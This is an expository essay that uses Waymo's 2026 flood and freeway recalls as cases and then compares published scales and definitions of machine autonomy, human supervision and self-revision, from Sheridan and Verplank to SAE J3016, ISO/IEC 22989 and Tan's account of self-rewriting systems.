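On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The company reported the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

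The car had already detected the danger but responded to it wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar conditions would not have prevented this. Slowing down helps with many hazards because it gives a car more time and makes any collision less severe, but the danger here came from the depth of the water, which slowing down does not change.

The right response depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that driving into deep water is ten times as bad as stopping on the road, and that slowing makes no difference to whether the car can get through. By Chow's rule, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is too deep is above 10%. A car that waits until it is fairly sure the water is too deep will drive into many floods. Stopping is also risky, because a following driver may not expect it, and the risk grows with the speed of traffic.

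Waymo applied an interim remedy on the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not yet change how the cars respond to water. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a formal recall of 3,791 vehicles. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) on 11 May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

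Floods stopped the taxis again on 18 November, when several got stuck on city streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to the Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. The entry also records that Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., but one car blocked a flooded intersection and water disabled another elsewhere in the city. Five days later, with more storms forecast, the company stopped Bay Area rides in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Seven months after the first flood, Waymo was still dealing with flood risk by keeping its cars off the road.

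### Closed lanes on the freeway

The freeway incidents began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to a failure to recognise the signs. It said that in the Bay Area the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

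A recognition failure is harder to guard against than the failures in the blackout and the flood, because the other safeguards depend on recognition. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to slow down, pull over or ask for help. The second explanation, that the car detected the cones but swerved between them to avoid a lorry, is closer to the flood case, because the car would have recognised the closure but ranked the dangers wrongly.

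Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again after those in the Bay Area, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. A software update between 16 and 29 June improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made remote agents better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and to those in the Bay Area around the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

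Rivers reports eight more incursions between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three days later three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. Around the same time, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

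The June update may have had some effect despite these incidents, because Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, and the November recall also covered a newer, sixth-generation system that the June recall had not. But the update clearly did not solve the problem in general. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on examples of one attack and then saw it lose to a variation. School buses may be another example. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and that most of the violations came after the company said the remedy was in place.

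On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways, which affected five of its service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes. Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways for now.

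Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for which it had already completed the repair, a software update, on 6 November. One of its cars had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed.

### Why the limits were so broad

In all three cases, people protected the public by limiting when or where the cars drove. Waymo's staff paused the service during the blackout, its safety committee took the cars off freeways, and in November a regulator separately banned them from freeways. The cars could not have made these changes themselves, because each one sensed only the junction or lane it was in and could not determine from one incident that the whole fleet should stop using a type of road.

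Restricting the conditions in which a driverless taxi operates is quicker than updating its software. Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the flood, while the June software update reached the cars about four weeks after the incidents in the Bay Area. A restriction is also easier to verify, since a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

The drawback is that such limits have to be broad. Ideally, Waymo would have excluded only closed lanes, but a car cannot avoid a closed lane that it does not recognise. The company had to exclude every freeway instead, because it could identify freeways reliably. Similarly, it could not exclude each stretch of deep water, so it excluded places and times at which deep water was more likely. Such broad limits rule out many safe trips and can still miss cases, as happened with the stranded cars in San Francisco.

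This also limits how far planning can replace recognition. Waymo can add construction to its maps when road authorities announce it in advance, but it cannot do that for a crash that closes a lane a minute before the car arrives. The car itself then has to notice that it is outside its operational design domain, which requires the same ability that failed on the freeways.

### Average safety and rare events

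Despite these failures, Waymo's average safety record is strong. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the company's method in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They counted crashes regardless of fault and compared the rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for where Waymo drives and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower, although the margin of uncertainty was wide because such crashes are rare.

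Insurance data support the same conclusion. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for the driverless cars. Insurers have a financial reason to record claims carefully, so this result depends less on how well the police record crashes.

Both studies include Waymo employees among their authors, and outsiders cannot check everything they would like to, such as how often remote agents helped. Kusano and colleagues also compared driving on ordinary streets, so their result says little about freeways. Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers,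 which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet's true rate is r, the probability of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when

m = 3.0 / r ≈ 275 million miles

At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, a fleet would need more than a year to drive that far, and its software would change many times in that time.

Even with a precise average crash rate, a city would not know how the cars will behave in an emergency, because the average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a car is 100 times as likely as usual to crash in a situation that accounts for one mile in 100,000. That situation would raise the overall crash rate by only about 0.1%, which no study of this size could detect, but it could be very dangerous for everyone present.

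Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in construction zones 11 times in 40 days. That is about one incursion per 2 million miles at the fleet's February mileage, and the true rate was probably lower because the fleet had grown. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incursions, so they did not add to its crash rate. The California regulator still considered them an imminent hazard because workers and machinery were in the zones. Crash statistics also leave out any harm from cars that stop in a blackout and delay an ambulance.

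Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars have reduced injuries in the conditions they usually drive in, but weak evidence about rare or new conditions, in which many cars may fail together. After the blackout, Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said companies should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which could disable the mobile network along with the traffic lights and leave the cars unable to contact anyone for help.

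## Scales that grade autonomy by human supervision

A Waymo taxi drives without continuous human monitoring, but it can request advice from a remote agent, and Waymo's staff can order the whole fleet to park. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to grade such arrangements on scales, usually by how much a person still decides, approves or watches. These scales all concern autonomy of action, but some grade what a machine can do, some what its designers intend and some what its owner permits. The same machine can therefore get different grades on different scales, and most of these grades stay the same when conditions change.

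### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed ten levels of automation, which researchers now usually cite in a simplified form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
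| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

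The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because if the person doesn't respond, a level 5 system waits while a level 6 system acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

Even a simple machine can be hard to place on these scales. In the late 1970s, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded the routine and started it with a button. The arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and turned it again if it met more than a set resistance. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. The fact that a person chose the task suggests a low level of autonomy, but the arm determined for itself when the nut was free, which suggests a high one.

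Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, graded automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A mammography program, for example, can analyse images by itself while a doctor decides which patients to call back. They advised designers to consider first how automating a function would affect people, including their workload and skills, and then how reliable the automation would be and how serious its errors would be. In their view, automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways.

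### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the best-known scale, a standard for road vehicles called J3016. Its 2021 edition has six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the driver must always watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. These upper levels differ in who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits (the fallback) and in the range of conditions in which the system can operate (its operational design domain).

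| Level | Who handles the fallback? | In which conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | Wherever a human could reasonably drive |

A Level 3 car and a Level 4 car can behave identically on an ordinary trip, but they differ when something goes wrong. A Level 3 car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and that person may need several seconds to respond. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition even if nobody responds. Smith's objection to taxis that wait for remote help in a live traffic lane is based on this difference.

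A Level 4 system has complete autonomy of action inside its domain, where it does all the driving and deals with its own failures. It should not drive outside that domain. If conditions change during a trip and put the car outside its domain, the system has to stop safely or hand over to a person who is willing to drive.

The level does not indicate how large the domain is. A shuttle that follows one route around a campus can be at Level 4, and so can a taxi that covers a city. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the cars lost many of the roads where they could drive themselves but stayed at Level 4.

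J3016 also grades a system by the role its designers intend for it, not by how well it performs that role. A Level 4 car is still Level 4 when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. It has left its domain without detecting this, so it should have no autonomy at that moment, but it keeps driving.

### Performance, generality and the user's role

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do and how much autonomy people give it. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

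Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance, so a narrow system can reach the top performance level. They class Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman. Their autonomy levels run from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. Better performance makes higher autonomy possible, but people can choose a lower level. For example, a chess player who checks a finished game with Stockfish is using a superhuman system as a tool.

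A performance level holds only for conditions like those of the test. KataGo, for example, is superhuman at Go in general but not in the ring-shaped positions.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) describes a system by four properties instead of one grade: autonomy, generality, the complexity of its goals, and efficacy, which is its power to change its surroundings. Efficacy matters particularly for narrow systems, because a driverless taxi can injure people and a Go program cannot, even though both choose their own moves and have a single task.

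In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine one AI agent with fixed abilities and tools, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

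At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help with tasks such as summarising a report. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the agent does most of the work but consults the user, who can ask for changes but may be unable to take control directly. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks only for permission to take consequential actions or for help when it is stuck. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

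Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency but high autonomy, because it processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. Many narrow systems fit this description, since they can do very little but do it without supervision.

### Capability and permission

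In most workplaces, a person who can do something may still need permission to do it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this principle to AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. They object that scales modelled on the driving levels often combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. California's ban, for example, changed overnight what Waymo's cars were allowed to do but did not change their ability to drive on freeways.

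Their framework has two scales. The capability levels run from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, for a system that can run an entire operation and adapt as it goes. The permission levels describe what people do:

- A1, "hands on": a person starts each action.
- A2, "instructions on": the system gives advice and a person acts.
- A3, "eyes on": the system acts under supervision, and people approve its actions or can reverse them or limit the harm.
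- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": people set only the policies.

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. A system at C3, for instance, can have a permission level no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. Reversibility is important in this judgement. Zheng and colleagues point out that people can undo an AI system's change to a code repository, but not the commands it sends to an industrial chemical process.

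The ceilings do not suit narrow systems well. A thermostat turns the heating on and off all winter without supervision, but its capability is no higher than C1, so its ceiling would be A1, at which a person has to start each action. Zheng and colleagues accept in principle that a less capable system can have more freedom if its scope is small enough, but their ceilings do not allow this.

### Grading a warehouse robot

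Suppose a robot drives through a warehouse every night and photographs the steel shelves. It chooses its own route, and if it cannot continue, it pulls over and sends a message. A learned model examines the photographs for bent beams. When the model finds one, it proposes closing the aisle, and the warehouse software closes it if a supervisor approves. The owner has approved the robot for one building, with the main lights on and the shelves where its map shows them.

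On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the robot is at level 7 when it drives, because it acts and then reports, but at level 5 when it closes an aisle. J3016 does not cover warehouse robots, but its criteria would put the robot at Level 4, since it handles its own fallback within a limited domain. On Feng and colleagues' scale it is at L4, with the supervisor as approver. On Zheng and colleagues' scales it is at C3 and A3, because it completes a task people have defined and needs approval for its most important action. If it finds more bent beams than 90% of trained inspectors, Morris and colleagues would class it as an Expert narrow system.

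The scales use similar numbers for different amounts of human supervision. At level 4, a system on Sheridan and Verplank's scale only makes a suggestion, while an SAE system needs no human within its operating domain. A level 4 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme still asks for approval of consequential actions, but one in Zheng and colleagues' scheme may take irreversible steps without asking. Published levels of autonomy "rarely agree", according to a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

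Now the owner turns off half the lamps at night to save electricity. In full light the robot found 95 of every 100 bent beams, but in dim light it finds 60.

| Scale | Usual conditions | After the lights are dimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for driving, 5 for closing an aisle | The same |
| SAE levels, by analogy | 4 | Still 4, but the robot should stop |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert, narrow | Lower, if someone tests the robot again |
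| Feng and colleagues | L4 | Still L4 by design, but a certificate for the old conditions lapses |
| Zheng and colleagues | C3, A3 | The same until someone reviews the risk |

The supervisor still approves every closure, but this does not catch the new errors, because the supervisor sees only the beams that the robot flags. The 40 it misses never come up for approval. Low automation in decision-making cannot make up for poor automated analysis if the person has no other source of information.

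If the owner moves some racks and the robot detects that its map is wrong, it will stop and ask for help. It might ask ten times a night instead of once a week, but the supervisor would still be an approver. If the robot doesn't detect the change, it may assign a photograph to the wrong aisle. The supervisor could then approve closing a sound aisle while the one with the bent beam stays open.

Feng and colleagues propose the certificate in the table. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. A change to either could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it works only if people recognise the change as relevant. For example, a manager who dims the lights to save money may not realise that this changes the robot's environment.

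Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring an agent's level by the least human help it needs to reach a required success rate. Suppose the robot has to find 90% of bent beams. In full light it passes without help, which would make it L5. In dim light it passes only if a person also examines the photographs, which is closer to L2. By the definition, its level is the same in both cases because its designers have changed nothing. The test partly measures capability, which depends on the conditions, although the definition treats autonomy as independent of capability.

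None of these grades specifies who may retrain the robot for the new lighting. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat learning and adaptation as a separate dimension from autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance.

### The case against a single number

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. When the lights dim, the warehouse robot becomes less self-sufficient but stays just as self-directed. The paper calls this combination over-trust. The opposite error is under-reliance, and the paper's example is the early Mars rovers. Failure would have been so expensive that NASA had a large team of engineers manage them closely,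 which kept the rovers from fully using their capabilities.

Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A household thermostat needs no help in a house but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues write that software may "perform gloriously without supervision" in the circumstances its designers planned for but fail miserably when the context changes. An autonomy level assigned in one situation therefore does not show how much supervision the system would need in another.

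They have further objections to levels. It is not always clear which of two actions is more autonomous, so the levels may not form a consistent order. Levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent and imply that activities happen one after another, when many happen at once. Levels also give designers little help in making a machine's behaviour understandable to the people who work with it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). After reviewing many studies of autonomy levels funded by the Department of Defense, it found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and even counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also wrongly implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole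 mission. A drone's level can differ between functions and change during a flight. For example, the drone may take off and follow its route automatically while a person interprets its pictures, then fly home by itself if it loses contact.

The Defense Science Board thought the military used too little autonomy. It wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly to the person or the computer, and to let the allocation vary with mission phase and level of command. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeats the Board's definition of autonomy, which covers actions that are automatic or "self-governing" within "specified boundaries". This definition is close to the idea behind SAE's Level 4.

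Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. When they don't, the models' predictions fail to match what researchers observe. Jamieson and Skraaning want the field to study the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial experiments.

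### What levels are good for

The strongest reason for keeping levels is that they can settle who is responsible for what. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 determines whether a driver needs to watch the road, though it doesn't measure how safely the car drives. California uses the same boundary in its regulations on testing autonomous vehicles, which apply to Levels 3 to 5 and so don't cover systems that need a driver's constant supervision. Using levels to assign responsibility is compatible with the Defense Science Board's criticism, which concerned the design of machines.

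However, a law can allocate responsibility without numbered levels of autonomy. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does so by distinguishing automated journeys with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, from those without one.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the driving levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. It uses Feng and colleagues' levels as one part of a risk assessment, with L1 and L2 counted as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. Assessors also score the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many people a failure could affect and whether the system's actions are reversible.

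This partly answers the objection that one number hides too much. A system that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on the twelfth averages only 1.17, which would suggest low risk. Liu and colleagues therefore put a system in the highest tier if it scores 3 on any dimension. The warehouse robot could be in that tier despite its L4 grade if, for example, the assessors thought that closing the wrong aisle could cause irreversible harm.

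Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess a system when its capabilities, tools or context change, but a particular person has to be responsible for doing so. In the warehouse, the supervisor approves closures and the owner sets the robot's approved conditions, but neither is assigned to check whether the robot can still find bent beams after the lights are dimmed.

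## Accounts that tie autonomy to changing one's own behaviour

The warehouse robot will keep missing bent beams in dim light until a person retrains it or turns the lights back up. On several accounts that do not grade supervision, the robot had little autonomy to begin with, because it could not change its own behaviour. These accounts differ over whether a system must be able to change what it knows, its program or its purpose.

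### Learning from experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, write that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it senses itself. Their examples are two insects, with evolution as the designer. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. Unlike the beetle, the wasp responds to the change, but it never learns that its plan is failing.

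This kind of autonomy comes in degrees and can grow. An agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random, so Russell and Norvig advise designers to build some in. With enough experience, the agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of that initial knowledge. One of their examples is a taxi that brakes on a wet road and learns how quickly it slows down. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car that learned this on ice could start braking 90 metres before an obstacle instead of 36.

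The agent does not have to set its own standard of success. In Russell and Norvig's design for a learning agent, a component called the critic compares results with a fixed performance standard. They place this standard outside the agent so that the agent cannot change it to suit its own behaviour.

Their criterion is harder to apply to a system that learned a great deal and then stopped. KataGo learned most of its play from games against itself, so it relies little on its designers' knowledge of Go. But once its parameters are fixed, it learns nothing from new games. Like the wasp, it kept repeating a mistake, losing to the ring-shaped attack in the same way until its developers retrained it.

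### Changing one's purpose or domain

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), sets a stricter condition. It defines a system as automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions, but as autonomous only if it can change its goal or where it is meant to be used without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such outside constraints is "heteronomous".

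By these definitions, a driverless taxi is automated and heteronomous. It would be autonomous if it could decide for itself to start using freeways its operator had excluded, or to deliver parcels instead of carrying passengers. Entering a closed lane by mistake would not make it autonomous, because the car would leave its approved conditions without changing them. Learning to brake better on ice would not make it autonomous either, because its domain and goal would stay the same. ISO/IEC has a separate term, continuous learning, for training that goes on while a system is in use.

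Other bodies use "autonomy" to mean something close to the opposite. A draft lexicon for new kinds of aviation from BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy by a scale of human oversight and control. The EU's machinery rules, quoted by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, call a mobile machine autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The institute objects that a machine would then stop being autonomous whenever an essential safety function failed, although it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

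*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) mixes autonomy with a system's ability to change its own behaviour. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision. But its six levels of autonomy depend on other properties, including whether a system can learn during operation (level 4) and whether it can modify or copy itself (level 6). A locked driving network that always gives the same output for the same input, by a process nobody can follow, would be at level 2 even if it drove across a city without supervision.

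### Who executes a decision and who may revise it

Tan offers the most detailed account of autonomy as the power to revise. He writes about systems software, such as databases and schedulers, but his distinctions apply more widely. He separates occupancy, which is who or what executes a decision, from revision authority, which is who may change how the decision is made. A learned model can make millions of decisions a day without any authority to change how it makes them. Tan calls such a model "an expensive resident" and does not consider it autonomous.

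He specifies what a system may revise by sorting decisions into four levels, with the system's purpose above them as level 0. The table shows these levels for an imaginary card-payment filter.

| Level | What someone or something decides | In the payment filter | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, purpose | What the system is for | Stop fraud without blocking genuine customers | – |
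| L1, design | The components, their connections, the objective and the limits | The filter receives the amount of each payment and must answer within a second | Months |
| L2, implementation | The program that does the job within that design | Flag payments above a threshold | Days |
| L3, policy | The settings of that program | The threshold is £500 | Milliseconds to hours |
| L4, runtime | One use of the program | Flag this payment of £620 | Nanoseconds to milliseconds |

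The choice at each level determines the options at the next. The designers' choice of inputs limits which programs are possible, and the program determines which settings exist. Tan defines adaptation as revising the choice at one level in response to new information, while the levels above stay fixed. A runtime decision cannot adapt, because the system uses it only once. Only the settings, program or design behind it can change.

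This account has three grades of autonomy. A self-tuning system revises its own settings. In a self-rewriting system, an AI writes a new program to do the same job within the same design. In a self-architecting system, the AI also revises the design, and people decide only the purpose. Tan regards the last grade as an aspiration because a new design also changes the tests engineers use to check the system, and someone then has to check the new tests.

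The lower two grades have existing examples. Tan says nearly every adaptive system built before AI could write code was self-tuning at most. He divides each grade into a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision, and a strong form, in which the system itself detects the need. He believes most of the protection against changing conditions comes from automating this detection, since a system that rewrites itself only on request still depends on a person to notice that something is wrong.

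### Can a self-tuning system tell that it is inadequate?

Tan claims that a self-tuning system "cannot even represent its own inadequacy". Suppose the payment filter adjusts its threshold every week, using reports of confirmed fraud. Fifty of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent. At first, every fraudulent payment is above £500 and every genuine one is below, so the filter makes no errors with a threshold of £500.

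Then the fraudsters switch to payments of less than £5, while genuine payments stay above that amount. The filter can still only flag payments above some threshold. If it sets the threshold at zero, it flags everything and makes 950 errors. It tunes itself to its best setting, a threshold so high that it flags nothing. This makes 50 errors, because it misses every fraudulent payment. A rule that flagged payments below £5 would make no errors, but no setting of this program produces that rule.

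Tan calls this saturation. The filter can compare thresholds, but it cannot determine whether a threshold is the right kind of rule, because that decision is made at the level above.

He is right about the filter's options, but the failure does not have to go unnoticed. Tuning the filter requires data on which payments were fraudulent, so the filter can also record that its best setting now makes 50 errors per 1,000 instead of none. That number does not show whether another kind of rule would do better or whether the new frauds are harder to recognise. But the filter could still alert a person, even if it is not allowed to rewrite itself.

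The danger also depends on how wide a range of behaviour the settings allow. A threshold is a single number, whereas a neural network with many parameters could learn to flag both very large and very small payments through retraining alone. Tan still classes retraining as self-tuning, because he counts a network's parameters as settings. He acknowledges that the boundary between settings and code is a convention. The same threshold is a setting if it is stored in a configuration file and code if it is written into the program.

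Tan's remedy for saturation is an escalation detector, which recognises when tuning has stopped working and starts a rewrite. He considers the detector the most valuable missing part and says it is harder to build than the ability it monitors. He also requires a verification procedure for every new program and a verified fallback that does not use AI. People keep control of the purpose, the objective and the rules the system must never break. Tan calls a system "AI-native" if it meets these conditions and an AI also chooses whether code, a model or something else makes each decision.

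A fallback that engineers verified under earlier conditions limits the damage only if it still works under the new ones. Tan argues that the combined system can do no worse than its fallback, provided that it can switch back quickly and without corrupting its data. But in the payment example, the obvious fallback is the old filter, which catches none of the new fraud. Tan also notes that attackers could craft inputs that make the system rewrite itself or steer the result of the rewrite.

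### The car and the company that maintains it

Tan applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. The car runs a locked policy, but the company collects data from its trips, develops a new version, tests it in simulation and sends it to the fleet. Tan argues that "autonomy is a property of the maintenance loop, not of the artifact". He thinks asking whether the car alone is autonomous makes as little sense as asking whether a parked car is.

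Tan classes this loop as self-rewriting, but by his own definition an AI has to do the revising. A safety board at Waymo decided on the recalls for floods and closed lanes, and the company has not said how much of its driving software an AI writes. If engineers write the updates, the loop has no grade on Tan's ladder, and if an AI writes them when engineers ask, it counts only as the weak form. An organisation of people and software has the power to revise the driving software, and calling the whole organisation autonomous obscures how much the people do.

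Tan's advice to examine the loop is still useful. A closed lane that the cars do not recognise will remain a danger until someone notices the pattern, develops a correction and confirms that it works. Waymo's June update, for example, did not end the incursions. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis could learn more from the record of such corrections than from the absence of a driver.

### Kriuk's definition of a narrow system

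Kriuk draws the opposite conclusion from the same maintenance work. If a team of five engineers has to retrain a model every quarter, he counts their work as evidence that the model is not autonomous. He defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person changes its behaviour from outside whenever a change in the setting requires it. The number of tasks the system can do is irrelevant. He considers most general-purpose models narrow because people adapt them to new uses by writing prompts, retraining them or choosing which documents they can consult.

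This definition conflicts with the usual one, which is based on task and counts a chess program as narrow but not a large language model. Kriuk's independent monograph reports no experiments, so the definition is one author's proposal rather than established usage. Two simple cases show where it works and where it needs revision.

The definition makes more sense if "behaviour" means the rule a system follows rather than what the system does. An ordinary thermostat runs the heating for longer on a cold night without anyone touching it. If "behaviour" meant what the thermostat does, it would have adapted by itself and would not be narrow with respect to the weather, which is a strange result for a switch with one rule. If "behaviour" means the rule, the thermostat is narrow, because the cold does not require a new rule and a family that goes on holiday has to lower the target temperature by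 hand.

A newer thermostat might learn when the house is empty and lower the target itself. Read strictly, the definition requires people to make every necessary change, so this ability alone would mean the thermostat is not narrow. Kriuk avoids that result by treating narrowness as a matter of degree, measured by how many human interventions a system needs. A thermostat that needs one adjustment a year may then be less narrow than a language model whose operators rewrite its prompt every week. He would accept this because he regards narrowness and capability as independent.

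The second case is a model that learns from its prompt. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' messages. When the company launches a product, an employee adds five correctly labelled messages about it to the prompt. The model then sorts similar messages correctly, although its parameters have not changed. Kriuk counts prompting as adaptation by a human when he discusses narrow systems, but his fuller definition of adaptive intelligence lists in-context learning (learning from a prompt) among the ways a system can reconfigure itself.

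Both descriptions fit, because the employee chose the examples and the model inferred the pattern. If a program added a message to the prompt whenever a customer corrected its label, nobody at the company would have to intervene, and the same model would be part of an adaptive system. The classification depends on whether the system includes only the model or also whatever supplies its prompt. Tan's account has the same difficulty with the taxi and its fleet.

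### Keeping autonomy and adaptation apart

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) avoids some of these problems by using three criteria. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it changes state without one, and adaptable if it changes the rules by which its state changes. An ordinary thermostat is interactive. One with a built-in timer that starts the heating every morning is also autonomous in this sense. The thermostat that learns when the house is empty is adaptable as well.

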